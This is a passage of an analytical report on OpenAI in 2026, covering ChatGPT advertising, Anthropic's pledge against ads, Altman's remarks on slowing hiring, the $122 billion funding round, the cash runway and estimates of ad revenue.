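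Hitzig's argument is a prediction, and one company's history can't prove it. OpenAI also has a financial reason to keep its word, because people who stop trusting ChatGPT may cancel their subscriptions or switch to Gemini. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the ad business. The September 2025 forecast put revenue from free users and new products at $2 billion in 2026, and ChatGPT's other revenue, mostly subscriptions, at $20 billion. For 2030, the figures were $60 billion and $90 billion. If the forecast is right, OpenAI has much more to lose than to gain from intrusive ads in 2026, but the two will be far closer by 2030. So even if OpenAI keeps its word during the test, that won't tell us much about whether Hitzig is right.

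OpenAI has already made targeting more precise. In February it promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". By August it was offering "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means groups of people chosen from an advertiser's own data, such as a customer list (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). This doesn't necessarily break the promise, since such groups can be large. In the same post OpenAI repeated that ads don't influence answers and wrote that its measures of trust had "remained strong", but published no figures.

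Hitzig proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. OpenAI could keep the ads but give an independent board binding power over the use of conversations for advertising. Alternatively, a trust or cooperative could control users' data and be legally required to act in their interests. The surcharge would replace some of the money from ads, though a company might lose business customers to cheaper rivals if it were the only one charging it. The other two would let OpenAI keep ad revenue but prevent it from changing the rules on its own.

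### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic announced on February 4 that it would keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a person who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads separate from the answers would reward it for keeping people in the app longer, though the most helpful conversation may be short. Like Hitzig, Anthropic expects such incentives to grow once a company builds ad revenue into its targets.

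Anthropic's pledge came with four commercials mocking ads in AI conversations, two of them for the Super Bowl on February 8 (Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026)). Altman called them "funny" but "clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them" because users would reject them (Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*). He also argued that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, so the companies had different problems. He said Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wanted to reach the billions of people who can't pay for a subscription.

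Altman was right that the commercials showed something OpenAI had promised not to do, but that doesn't answer Anthropic's written argument about whether such promises last. His point about free users is stronger. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and had far fewer free users to support, so it gave up little revenue by not running ads. But Claude also has a free version, so Altman's remark about rich people was an exaggeration.

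Anthropic's pledge isn't binding either. The company wrote that if it ever needed to revisit the decision, it would be open about its reasons.

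## Altman's January 2026 statement that hiring would slow

On January 26, 2026, ten days after OpenAI announced the ads, Altman said that the company planned to "dramatically slow down" its growth in staff. Some of the press took this as another sign that OpenAI was short of money, but Altman gave a different reason. Less than eight weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce by the end of the year.

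### What Altman said

Altman made the remark at a livestreamed town hall. The event's page on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, calls it a conversation with "builders from across the AI ecosystem", mostly meaning people who make products with AI models. Gairola (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring* that someone asked whether AI had changed how OpenAI hires and interviews people. Altman answered that the company would grow more slowly because it expected to "do so much more with fewer people". He said this was not a hiring freeze.

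Altman also wanted to avoid layoffs. He said that if a company hires "super aggressively" and then finds that AI can do much of the work, it has to have a "very uncomfortable conversation" with its staff. OpenAI would therefore "hire more slowly but keep hiring".

### Productivity or a shortage of cash?

Altman's explanation fits his other remarks that day. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that he also predicted engineers would spend much less time typing and debugging code, and described OpenAI employees using AI agents to build personal tools. He warned that a company slow to adopt AI would be "outcompeted by a fully AI company".

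Programmers were taking up these tools. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that weekly users of Codex, its programming agent, had more than tripled since the start of the year to 1.6 million. But neither Gairola nor Tarre reports any figure from Altman for how much more OpenAI's own staff were getting done. Altman also had a commercial reason to praise the tools, since many in his audience were potential customers.

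Higher productivity could also lead a fast-growing company to want more engineers, since each one can produce more. According to Tarre, Altman made a similar argument at the same event, saying he expected cheaper software to increase demand for people who can tell computers what to do.

Tangermann gives the other reading in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, an article for the technology site Futurism. The article connects the remark to the code red, the ads, OpenAI's cash burn and its data-center plans, and mentions experts' warnings that the company could run out of cash within 18 months. Those warnings were plausible, since OpenAI began 2026 with about $40 billion, enough to last about 20 months under its own forecasts at the time if it raised no more money.

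There were also signs of weak growth. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the company missed several monthly sales targets in 2026.

These facts show that OpenAI had reasons to save money, but not that it slowed hiring to do so. Tangermann cites no document or insider linking the two. Altman didn't give money as a reason, but that isn't strong evidence against a financial motive, because a chief executive trying to raise up to $100 billion is unlikely to announce that he can't afford more staff. An estimate of how much cash slower hiring could have saved would be more useful.

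### What an employee costs

OpenAI pays its staff very well, but mostly in shares. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that share-based pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the total at 46.2 percent of revenue, which also works out to $6 billion. The average for 18 large technology companies before they went public was about 6 percent of revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.3 billion, equivalent to about $2 million a year for each of its 4,500 employees at the time.

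Existing shareholders bear the cost of these awards because each then owns a smaller share of the company. The awards use no cash, so the cash OpenAI saves by not hiring someone depends on the rest of that person's pay.

OpenAI hasn't published that figure for the whole company, but its British subsidiary has to file accounts. In *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, Ingham (2026) reports that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people that year. It spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries (about £794,000 per person) and £168 million on share-based pay (about £1.5 million per person). The subsidiary therefore paid about 52 pence in wages for every pound of share-based pay.

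If the same ratio held across OpenAI, an average employee with $1.5 million in shares would also have received about $780,000 in cash. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it may be too high for a typical new hire. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports that OpenAI granted researchers and engineers one-time bonuses in August 2025, some worth several million dollars. If the British wage figure includes any of these bonuses, ordinary salaries were lower than it suggests. Sales staff probably also earn less than researchers. But the estimate leaves out payroll taxes, office space and recruiting costs.

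### What 1,000 fewer hires would save

Altman never said how many fewer people OpenAI would hire. As an illustration, if it hired 1,000 fewer than it otherwise would have, equal to a quarter of its 2025 workforce, it would save about $0.8 billion in cash over a full year, at $780,000 per person.

| Compared with | $ billion | Savings as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash burn in 2026, as forecast when Altman spoke | 17 | 5% |
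| Cash burn in 2026, as forecast in February | 25 | 3% |
| Cash burn in 2026, as forecast in December | 45 | 2% |
| Expected spending on computing power in 2026 | 50 | 2% |
| Microsoft's charges to OpenAI in 2025 | 17.2 | 5% |

The Microsoft figure is from Zitron. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends $0.8 billion on computing power in about six days.

The savings in 2026 would be even smaller, at about $0.4 billion, or 2 percent of the lowest burn forecast in the table. If hiring had been spread evenly over the year, the new employees would have drawn an average of only about half a year's pay by December.

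If OpenAI had stayed at 4,500 people instead of growing to 8,000, it would have saved about $2.7 billion in a full year, or 8 percent of the $35 billion it then expected to burn in 2027. That would help, but it wouldn't be enough to rescue a company that was running out of cash.

OpenAI could have saved as much by trimming its computing plans slightly. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup data-center capacity alone, in case demand exceeded its expectations. Cutting that by 1 percent would save more than going without 1,000 employees for a year, although signed contracts might make the cut harder to carry out.

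Slower hiring would reduce OpenAI's reported losses more than its cash spending. With share-based pay included, 1,000 fewer employees would reduce the operating loss by about $2.3 billion a year, or 11 percent of the 2025 loss. Existing shareholders would also keep a larger part of the company. A finance chief preparing for a stock listing might care about both, which is a plausible financial motive for hiring less. This motive has little to do with a shortage of cash, and there is no direct evidence for it either.

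### Did hiring slow?

Hiring probably didn't slow in the way Altman described, at least not at first. On March 21, the *Financial Times* cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter in reporting that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). OpenAI didn't immediately comment, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report.

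The plan called for faster hiring. If OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025, it added roughly 500 in the first three months of 2026, or fewer than 200 a month. It would have to add about 375 a month to reach 8,000 by December.

Most of the new employees were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Altman had said AI was changing engineering the most. OpenAI also wanted more specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help business customers use its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* connects much of the hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside companies, which requires developers to work at the customer's site. Selling agents therefore created more work for people, even if agents reduced the work inside OpenAI.

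Competition probably explains part of the change. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) points to credit card data suggesting that OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have held back on hiring until it raised more money, but this seems unlikely because the savings would have been so small. The dates do fit, since OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment on February 27, between Altman's remark and the newspaper's report.

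OpenAI was also missing its monthly sales targets around the time it made these plans. Insiders worried about whether it could pay for its computing infrastructure, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Bloomberg Government summarizes. If managers had seen cutting staff costs as an important way to save cash, they would probably have planned fewer hires in those months.

It is harder to find out what happened after March, because the available counts disagree.

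- The Information put OpenAI's staff at more than 3,000 in late November 2025, at roughly 4,500 on March 26, 2026, and at roughly 4,500 again on July 16.
- Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) estimates that there were 10,021 employees in June 2026, and 1,649 active job postings in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025.
- FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from a website that tracks job boards, counted 749 open positions at OpenAI on August 21.

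The Information's numbers could mean that OpenAI stopped growing in the spring, but the publication may not have updated its figure. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, counts more than twice as many employees as the press did and classifies OpenAI's foundation as a financial services company, so its total deserves little trust. The increase in job postings is more believable, because a consistent counting error would affect both years. FirstIn's count includes some positions that had been open for two or three years, and advertised jobs may go unfilled. Still, 749 openings would be about one for every six employees, far too many for a company that had nearly stopped hiring.

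Office leases are better evidence of what OpenAI intended, since a company has to pay for the space even if it sits empty. By March OpenAI had leased more than a million square feet in San Francisco. In April it leased a London office with room for 544 people. It had about 200 employees in the city at the time, and Ingham reports that it planned to more than double that number.

OpenAI may have hired more slowly than planned, judging by its share-based pay, which rose 13 percent, from $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.6 billion in the third. If OpenAI had hired steadily toward 8,000 employees, its average staff would have grown by nearly half between those quarters. New employees, especially in sales, may have received much smaller share awards than earlier ones, which would hide some of the growth. Even so, it is doubtful that OpenAI was on course for 8,000. No reliable count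 for the end of the year has appeared.

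## The money raised from investors in 2026

OpenAI had enough cash to keep operating when it announced the ads, but it needed to raise much more within about a year and a half. It began 2026 with about $40 billion in cash and securities. More than half of this had come from the Japanese investment company SoftBank three weeks before the announcement. SoftBank paid OpenAI $22.5 billion on December 26, 2025, completing a commitment it had made that March, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

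### How long $40 billion would last

In February, OpenAI raised its forecast of the cash it would burn in 2026 from $17 billion to $25 billion. In both forecasts, it expected the burn to more than double in 2027. $40 billion would last about 20 months under the older forecast and about 15 under the newer one.

Ads could do little to extend the runway directly. The older forecast included $2 billion in 2026 from free users and new products. Without that income, OpenAI would have burned $19 billion and had a runway of about 2.1 years, so ads added at most three months, while SoftBank's December payment added more than a year.

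Three days before the ad announcement, Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, published a *New York Times* essay titled *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money* (2026). Futurism quotes his prediction that OpenAI could run out "over the next 18 months". Mallaby accepts that AI's promise is real but doubts that investors can supply enough money to develop it. He thinks companies such as OpenAI will probably use up their cash before the technology earns large profits, and he expects Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company to absorb OpenAI.

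Mallaby's estimate of 18 months falls between the 15 and 20 months that OpenAI's own forecasts implied without new money. Five days later, Friar published an essay on revenue and computing power, though she didn't address it to him. Reuters highlighted her statement that ChatGPT's user numbers were still reaching record highs, but this is a weak answer to Mallaby's estimate because most users pay nothing.

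On March 31, 2026, OpenAI closed a funding round of $122 billion. Friar told Bloomberg that it "blows out of the water even the largest IPO that's ever been done", the news site NCT reported. Even after this round, Mallaby again saw a real chance later in 2026 that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months, according to Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*.

### The $122 billion round

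OpenAI announced the first $110 billion on February 27, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The other $12 billion came from Microsoft and many funds and asset managers, and included more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through banks. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the investment and $852 billion after it, so they received about 14 percent of the company.

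OpenAI (2026) announced the $122 billion as "committed capital", which was accurate because most of the money had not arrived. The company's cash rose from about $40 billion to $73 billion in the first quarter, even after burning $3.7 billion, so investors must have paid in about $37 billion by the end of March, or 30 percent of the total.

| Investor | Promised, $ billion | Paid by March 31, $ billion | Later payments, $ billion |
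|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50 | 15 | 13.7 in the second quarter, 21.3 in July |
| Nvidia | 30 | about 10 (by subtraction) | Not disclosed |
| SoftBank | 30 | 0 | 10 on April 1, 10 on July 1, 10 due on October 1 |
| Others | 12 | 12 (assumed) | – |
| **Total** | **122** | **about 37** | |

The Nvidia figure is a guess that depends on the other figures. It assumes that the smaller investors paid in full at the close and that SoftBank's first payment, made on April 1 in Japan, came too late to count. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it paid in stages. Nvidia (2026) reported that it added a net $17.9 billion to its holdings in all private companies in the quarter that ended on April 26, and that it still had $27 billion of investments to make.

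SoftBank borrowed the money for its first two payments. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) says that it planned to use bridge loans, short-term loans that a borrower expects to replace with other financing. After all three payments, SoftBank would have invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent.

Amazon's terms were the most complicated. It owed $15 billion on March 31. It could buy the other $35 billion in shares whenever it liked, but had to buy them if OpenAI went public or reached a certain milestone. GeekWire reports that this commitment would expire at the end of 2028, and that the companies blacked out the milestone in the public filing. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can match people at most kinds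 of thinking. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His statement doesn't rule out the report, because the report said AGI would trigger a payment rather than end a deal.

Amazon had invested the full $50 billion by July 31, although OpenAI had not gone public, and gave no reason for paying early, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. At least the second-quarter payment was probably voluntary, because reaching the milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days.

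### Suppliers as investors

The three largest investors, which promised $110 billion of the $122 billion, are also OpenAI's suppliers or data-center partners.

NeoFeed (2026) reports that agreements like these, which link suppliers, customers and investors, have led some experts to worry about a bubble. A supplier gives OpenAI cash in return for shares, and OpenAI buys the supplier's products. The supplier's higher reported sales make demand for AI look stronger, which may encourage others to invest. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this demand comes from people who want to use AI and how much from the suppliers' own money. If OpenAI failed, its suppliers would lose both a large customer and their investment.

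Nvidia had planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in ten installments as OpenAI's need for computing power grew. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) reported that the talks had broken down by the end of January 2026, two weeks after the ad announcement, because some people at Nvidia had concerns about the deal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the next day that the $100 billion "was never a commitment". A simpler $30 billion share purchase replaced the plan, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

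Amazon's investment remained tied to its sales to OpenAI. On the day Amazon agreed to invest, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion cloud contract with the company by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chips. Amazon would no longer have owed the conditional $35 billion if the companies' collaboration agreement had ended before Amazon paid it.

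Nvidia defends its investments as a way to build its market. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that it invests where necessary to ensure that companies build computing capacity around its hardware, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026). This explains why the investments make sense for Nvidia, but it also partly supports the objection, because it means that some of this capacity might not exist without Nvidia's money.

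A better answer is that the suppliers' money covers only part of what OpenAI owes them. Amazon's $50 billion is half of the $100 billion that OpenAI added to its Amazon contract, so OpenAI has to find the rest elsewhere. OpenAI also has many real customers, who are expected to pay it about $35 billion in 2026. The objection is more convincing about OpenAI's valuation. The funds and asset managers with nothing to sell to OpenAI paid the same price as the suppliers but contributed less than a tenth of the money, so their participation is only weak evidence that $852 billion was a fair price.

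### Ads as part of the pitch

In March 2026 OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion a month, so investors in the spring round valued the company at about 35 times its annualized revenue. This valuation made sense only if they expected revenue to grow enormously, and OpenAI had to show them where the growth could come from.

OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 2030 figure is more than a quarter of the $350 billion in total revenue that OpenAI later forecast for that year. For the ad forecast, OpenAI assumed that its products would have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, about three times as many as ChatGPT had in spring 2026. Axios describes the forecasts as part of an effort to convince investors and potential backers of a stock listing that OpenAI had several kinds of revenue that could grow along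 with its computing costs.

When OpenAI announced the $122 billion, it also listed the ads among signs of its momentum, writing that they had reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. At 35 times revenue, $100 million would account for about $3.5 billion of the valuation, or 0.4 percent. Almost all of the ads' value to investors therefore lay in what they might earn later.

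There is little evidence that investors paid more because of the ads. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to the $730 billion valuation by February 27, only 18 days after the first ads appeared. Investors who joined in March, when OpenAI had early results from the ads, got the same price, though OpenAI may have set one price for the whole round. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chairman, cited OpenAI's technology and its "unparalleled global user base" as reasons for the investment and did not mention ads. He may still have been counting on them, since ads are one of the few ways to earn money from users who don't pay.

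The ad business was ten times larger by the end of August, when OpenAI called advertising "one pillar" of a "diversified business model". The next month the company began trying to raise more money, and investors were much less willing to provide it.

### The harder round of late 2026

OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When too few investors signed up, it reduced the target to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays these figures from a *Financial Times* report of December 1 that cited six people familiar with the fundraising. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit the rest. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that OpenAI's existing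 investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

Even the reduced valuation was almost 50 percent higher than March's, so the price may have been more of a problem than the company itself. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) reports that valuation was investors' main concern, followed by OpenAI's ability to keep raising cash. Forlini suggests that slowing revenue growth could be another reason.

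OpenAI also suffered by comparison with Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times*, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was 17 percent below Anthropic's at listing, and Anthropic was losing far less money.

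Investors also had a reason to wait for the listing, when the shares might be cheaper. Dina reports that two investors told the newspaper OpenAI might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved quickly. Anthropic's share price is an uncertain guide to what OpenAI could get. The *Financial Times* put Anthropic's value at $1.4 trillion around December 1, but Forlini wrote on December 4 that its shares were 45 percent above their offering price. Both can be right only if the shares rose by more than half in a few days.

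OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027. When it filed confidentially in June 2026, some of its executives and investors expected it to go public that autumn, according to The Energy Mag. But later that month the *New York Times* reported that the company was leaning toward 2027, according to Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. OpenAI was already considering a delay months before its revenue stalled and Anthropic's listing disappointed investors. Both events have since made a quick listing less attractive.

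OpenAI has no credit rating, so it can't easily borrow the money instead. In March it had a bank credit line of about $4.7 billion, which would cover little more than a month of its current cash burn. For one large project, it is relying on Nvidia's credit. In August Nvidia (2026) guaranteed up to $105 billion of an OpenAI affiliate's lease and power payments at SB Energy's data-center campus in Ohio. Nvidia will have to pay only if the affiliate defaults, and only after the first buildings are ready, which Nvidia expects in its 2029 fiscal year. In return, the campus will use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively. The guarantee ends if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

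### $130 billion in the bank

Despite these difficulties, OpenAI had far more money in December 2026 than when it announced the ads. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

This comes from one unnamed source, but it agrees with the other figures. OpenAI had $73 billion at the end of March and could expect another $85 billion from the spring round and $11 billion from the autumn one. Its forecast that it would burn $45 billion over the year implies that it spent about $37 billion from April through November, which leaves $132 billion. The calculation assumes that Nvidia and SoftBank have paid in full and that the $11 billion has arrived.

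| Date | Cash, $ billion | Yearly burn, $ billion | Runway, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, September forecast | 40 | 17 | 2.4 |
| End of 2025, February forecast | 40 | 25 | 1.6 |
| End of March 2026 | 73 | 25 | 2.9 |
| Early December 2026 | 130 | 45 | 2.9 |

OpenAI's cash has more than tripled since the start of the year, but its runway has grown much less because it is spending much faster. At a burn of $45 billion, the $40 billion it had at the start of the year wouldn't have lasted through 2026, although OpenAI would surely have spent less if it hadn't raised more.

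The first deadline for Mallaby's prediction is July 2027. Based on OpenAI's current forecasts, the company will still have about $105 billion then and about $85 billion at the end of that year. His prediction would come true on time only if revenue collapsed or spending increased by much more than it ever has.

The years 2028 through 2030 look less secure. If OpenAI's July forecast still holds, the company will burn $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, about $193 billion of it in the last three years. At an even rate over those three years, OpenAI would use up its remaining $85 billion by the spring of 2029. It would then need roughly $110 billion more to reach the end of 2030, almost as much as it raised in the spring 2026 round.

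## What the ads earned in 2026

ChatGPT's ads probably earned OpenAI between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion in 2026, about a third of the $2.5 billion it had told investors to expect. The business grew quickly all year, but it started from nothing in February. Even at December's pace of $3 billion a year, ad revenue was small next to the $45 billion in cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

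OpenAI showed the first ads on February 9. On March 26, a spokesperson said that annualized ad revenue had passed $100 million within six weeks of the launch (Reuters, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, 2026). That is just over $8 million a month (cafetechinenglish, *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets*, 2026). Press reports in April repeated the March figure.

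ChatGPT ads reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion by August 31. In early December, Friar told an industry event that the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

The $3 billion figure probably overstates what the ads would earn over a full year at their current size. Retailers compete hardest for ads when people shop most. Adobe, a software company, expected Americans to spend $275.1 billion online over the holiday season, including $15.1 billion on Cyber Monday (Rijo, 2026, *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%*). That would make Cyber Monday's sales more than three times the daily average for November and December, which are already busy months. If Friar's figure comes from a few days around Cyber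 Monday, the pace will probably fall in January. The $2 billion figure is a better guide to what the ads earn at ordinary times of year.

OpenAI hasn't published its ad revenue for the year. The table's estimate assumes that growth was steady between the announced figures and that a holiday period began around November 20.

| Period in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Estimated revenue earned, $ million |
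|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 26 | 0 to $100 million | 5 |
| March 26 to August 31 | $100 million to $1 billion | 170–240 |
| August 31 to November 20 | $1 billion to $2 billion | 320–335 |
| November 20 to December 31 | $2 billion to $3 billion | 225–335 |
| **Total** | | **720–915** |

The low estimates assume that revenue grew by a constant percentage and stayed at the $2 billion pace through December. The high estimates assume that it grew by a constant amount and ran at the $3 billion pace from November 20.

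When OpenAI announced the $1 billion pace, an analyst at the research firm EMARKETER predicted the shortfall. He said it was "all but impossible" for the company to meet its 2026 target of $2.5 billion, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). The ads had earned only about $0.2 billion by then, so OpenAI would have needed an average annualized pace of about $7 billion for the rest of the year.

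Ad revenue came fairly close to OpenAI's early 2025 forecast of about $1 billion from free users in 2026. OpenAI gave investors the higher target of $2.5 billion after the ad test had begun, so the test's early success seems to have made the company too optimistic.

### More advertisers, more countries

At first, OpenAI had more advertisers than places to put their ads. One large advertiser spent only 3 percent of a $250,000 budget over several weeks, according to The Keyword. At the original price of about $60 per thousand views, that $7,500 would have bought 125,000 views.

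In March, nearly 85 percent of American Free and Go users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20 percent of them saw one on a given day, according to Campaign Asia's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Ads trial surpasses $100 million in six weeks*. Some of the others hadn't opened ChatGPT that day. OpenAI could still earn much more by showing ads more often.

It isn't clear how often ads appear now. MGID, an advertising company, wrote on its blog that by April ads appeared in 49 percent of replies in the United States and 26.5 percent worldwide. The worldwide figure can't be right for ChatGPT as a whole, because ads were running in at most four countries and almost 90 percent of users live outside the United States and Canada. That figure may come from a sample of questions about shopping.

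OpenAI also made the ads easier to buy. The first advertisers had to commit to a high minimum spend and go through OpenAI's sales staff or an agency. In May, OpenAI opened a test version of Ads Manager, a website where businesses can set up their own campaigns. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) notes that this particularly helps small businesses that can't afford to have big agencies do all their ad buying. By late August, small and medium-sized businesses were bringing in what OpenAI called a "material share" of ad revenue.

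OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced bidding for clicks, so an advertiser pays only when someone visits its site, instead of for every view. OpenAI later added ads that charge only for a verifiable result, such as a sale. These arrangements move much of the risk from the advertiser to OpenAI, which earns nothing from an ad that people ignore. By August, most campaigns used pay-per-click pricing or aimed at a particular outcome.

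OpenAI has to know about results to charge for them, so it offers advertisers two ways to report sales. One is a "pixel", code on the advertiser's website that reports when a visitor from ChatGPT buys something. The other is a connection through which the advertiser's own computers can report sales.

OpenAI announced ad pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and had added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11. By the end of August, ads were available in more than 40 countries. EconoTimes puts the number at 89, perhaps because it includes the places in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa where OpenAI was about to open Ads Manager.

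Most of the growth between March and August came from new advertisers rather than higher spending by each one. In March, OpenAI had just over 600 advertisers, an average of roughly $165,000 a year each at the $100 million pace. In August it had "tens of thousands". If that means at least 20,000, the average was no more than $50,000 a year each.

The new customers included very large companies such as Amazon. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* that by November, Amazon was buying ads to reach holiday shoppers in ChatGPT while blocking the programs OpenAI uses to collect information from websites. Amazon is also a supplier to OpenAI and had invested $50 billion in the company earlier in the year.

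### Clicks without customers

Many advertisers were disappointed. Perloff reports in *OpenAI's First Advertisers Can't Prove ChatGPT Ads Work* that two executives at agencies that worked with the first advertisers said they couldn't show that the ads had produced measurable business results. Part of the problem was that OpenAI gave them little data. The click rate was also low. The Keyword reports that it was 0.91 percent in the early pilot, about a seventh of the usual rate for ads in Google's search engine.

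Complaints continued after the data improved. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* describes a June campaign in which the visitors seemed to be real people, but none were interested enough to buy. Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that another campaign, run by the marketing agency GrowthLine, got 314 clicks from about 46,000 views. The clicks cost $8.12 each and produced one lead, or potential customer, for $2,550.

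One campaign with 314 clicks is weak evidence. Even if 1 percent of visitors normally became leads, an advertiser would get at most one lead from that many clicks about 18 percent of the time. But another agency reported similar numbers, with a click rate of 0.6 percent and a price of about $7 a click, according to Stacked Marketer's *ChatGPT Ads underdeliver, OpenAI’s ad revenue doesn’t, and Claude has a twin* (2026). OpenAI's click count also didn't match the numbers in Google Analytics, a common tool for measuring website visits.

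OpenAI reports more favorable results. It cites an online retailer that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ChatGPT ads over 28 days, and a technology partner that found more than 80 percent of the visitors from the ads were new customers.

OpenAI chose these examples, and they are less impressive than they sound. If a third of each product's price is left after the cost of making and delivering it, a retailer with three dollars of sales per dollar of advertising only breaks even on the ads. Some of the buyers might have found the shop without the ads. The partner's figure is about visitors and doesn't measure how much they bought.

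The complaints may be partly out of date. OpenAI added location targeting, custom audiences and a system that looks for likely buyers only in August, after most of the disappointing campaigns had ended. The pace of ad revenue then doubled in less than three months, which would be surprising if nearly all advertisers had given up. But so many new advertisers are arriving that revenue can grow for a while even if few of them come back. The share of advertisers that renew their campaigns would be much better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

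### What users think

In March, OpenAI said it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed the ads. In June its advertising chief, David Dugan, said that people who saw an ad were much less likely to click away than when testing began, according to investingLive (2026).

OpenAI has released no numbers to support these statements, or the similar one it made in August. The March statement came only six weeks after launch, when most eligible users didn't see an ad on a typical day. A low dismissal rate could mean people don't mind the ads, or that they have learned to ignore them, which would fit the low click rates.

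Few people seem to have left ChatGPT because of ads. Weekly users rose from about 900 million in January to 1.2 billion in December, and the share who paid for a subscription rose too. But growth in countries that didn't have ads yet could hide losses elsewhere. It is also too early to tell whether users will slowly lose trust in ChatGPT, as Hitzig predicted when she resigned.

### The forecasts to 2030

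In spring 2026, OpenAI gave investors ad forecasts for five years. The revenue figures below come from Axios, and the revenue per user comes from Drecksler (2026), *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030*.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue, $ billion | 2.5 | 11 | 25 | 53 | 100 |
| Ad revenue per user, $ | 3.50 | 12 | – | – | nearly 60 |

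In the second row, OpenAI apparently counts only people who can see ads. At $60 per user, $100 billion in ad revenue would require about 1.7 billion users, far fewer than the 2.75 billion weekly users OpenAI expects in 2030.

Google took 15 years to reach $100 billion in annual ad revenue and Meta took 14, according to cafetechinenglish. OpenAI hopes to do it in under five years. Martin Peers suggested in The Information that OpenAI stop giving investors such long-range forecasts because nobody could take them seriously.

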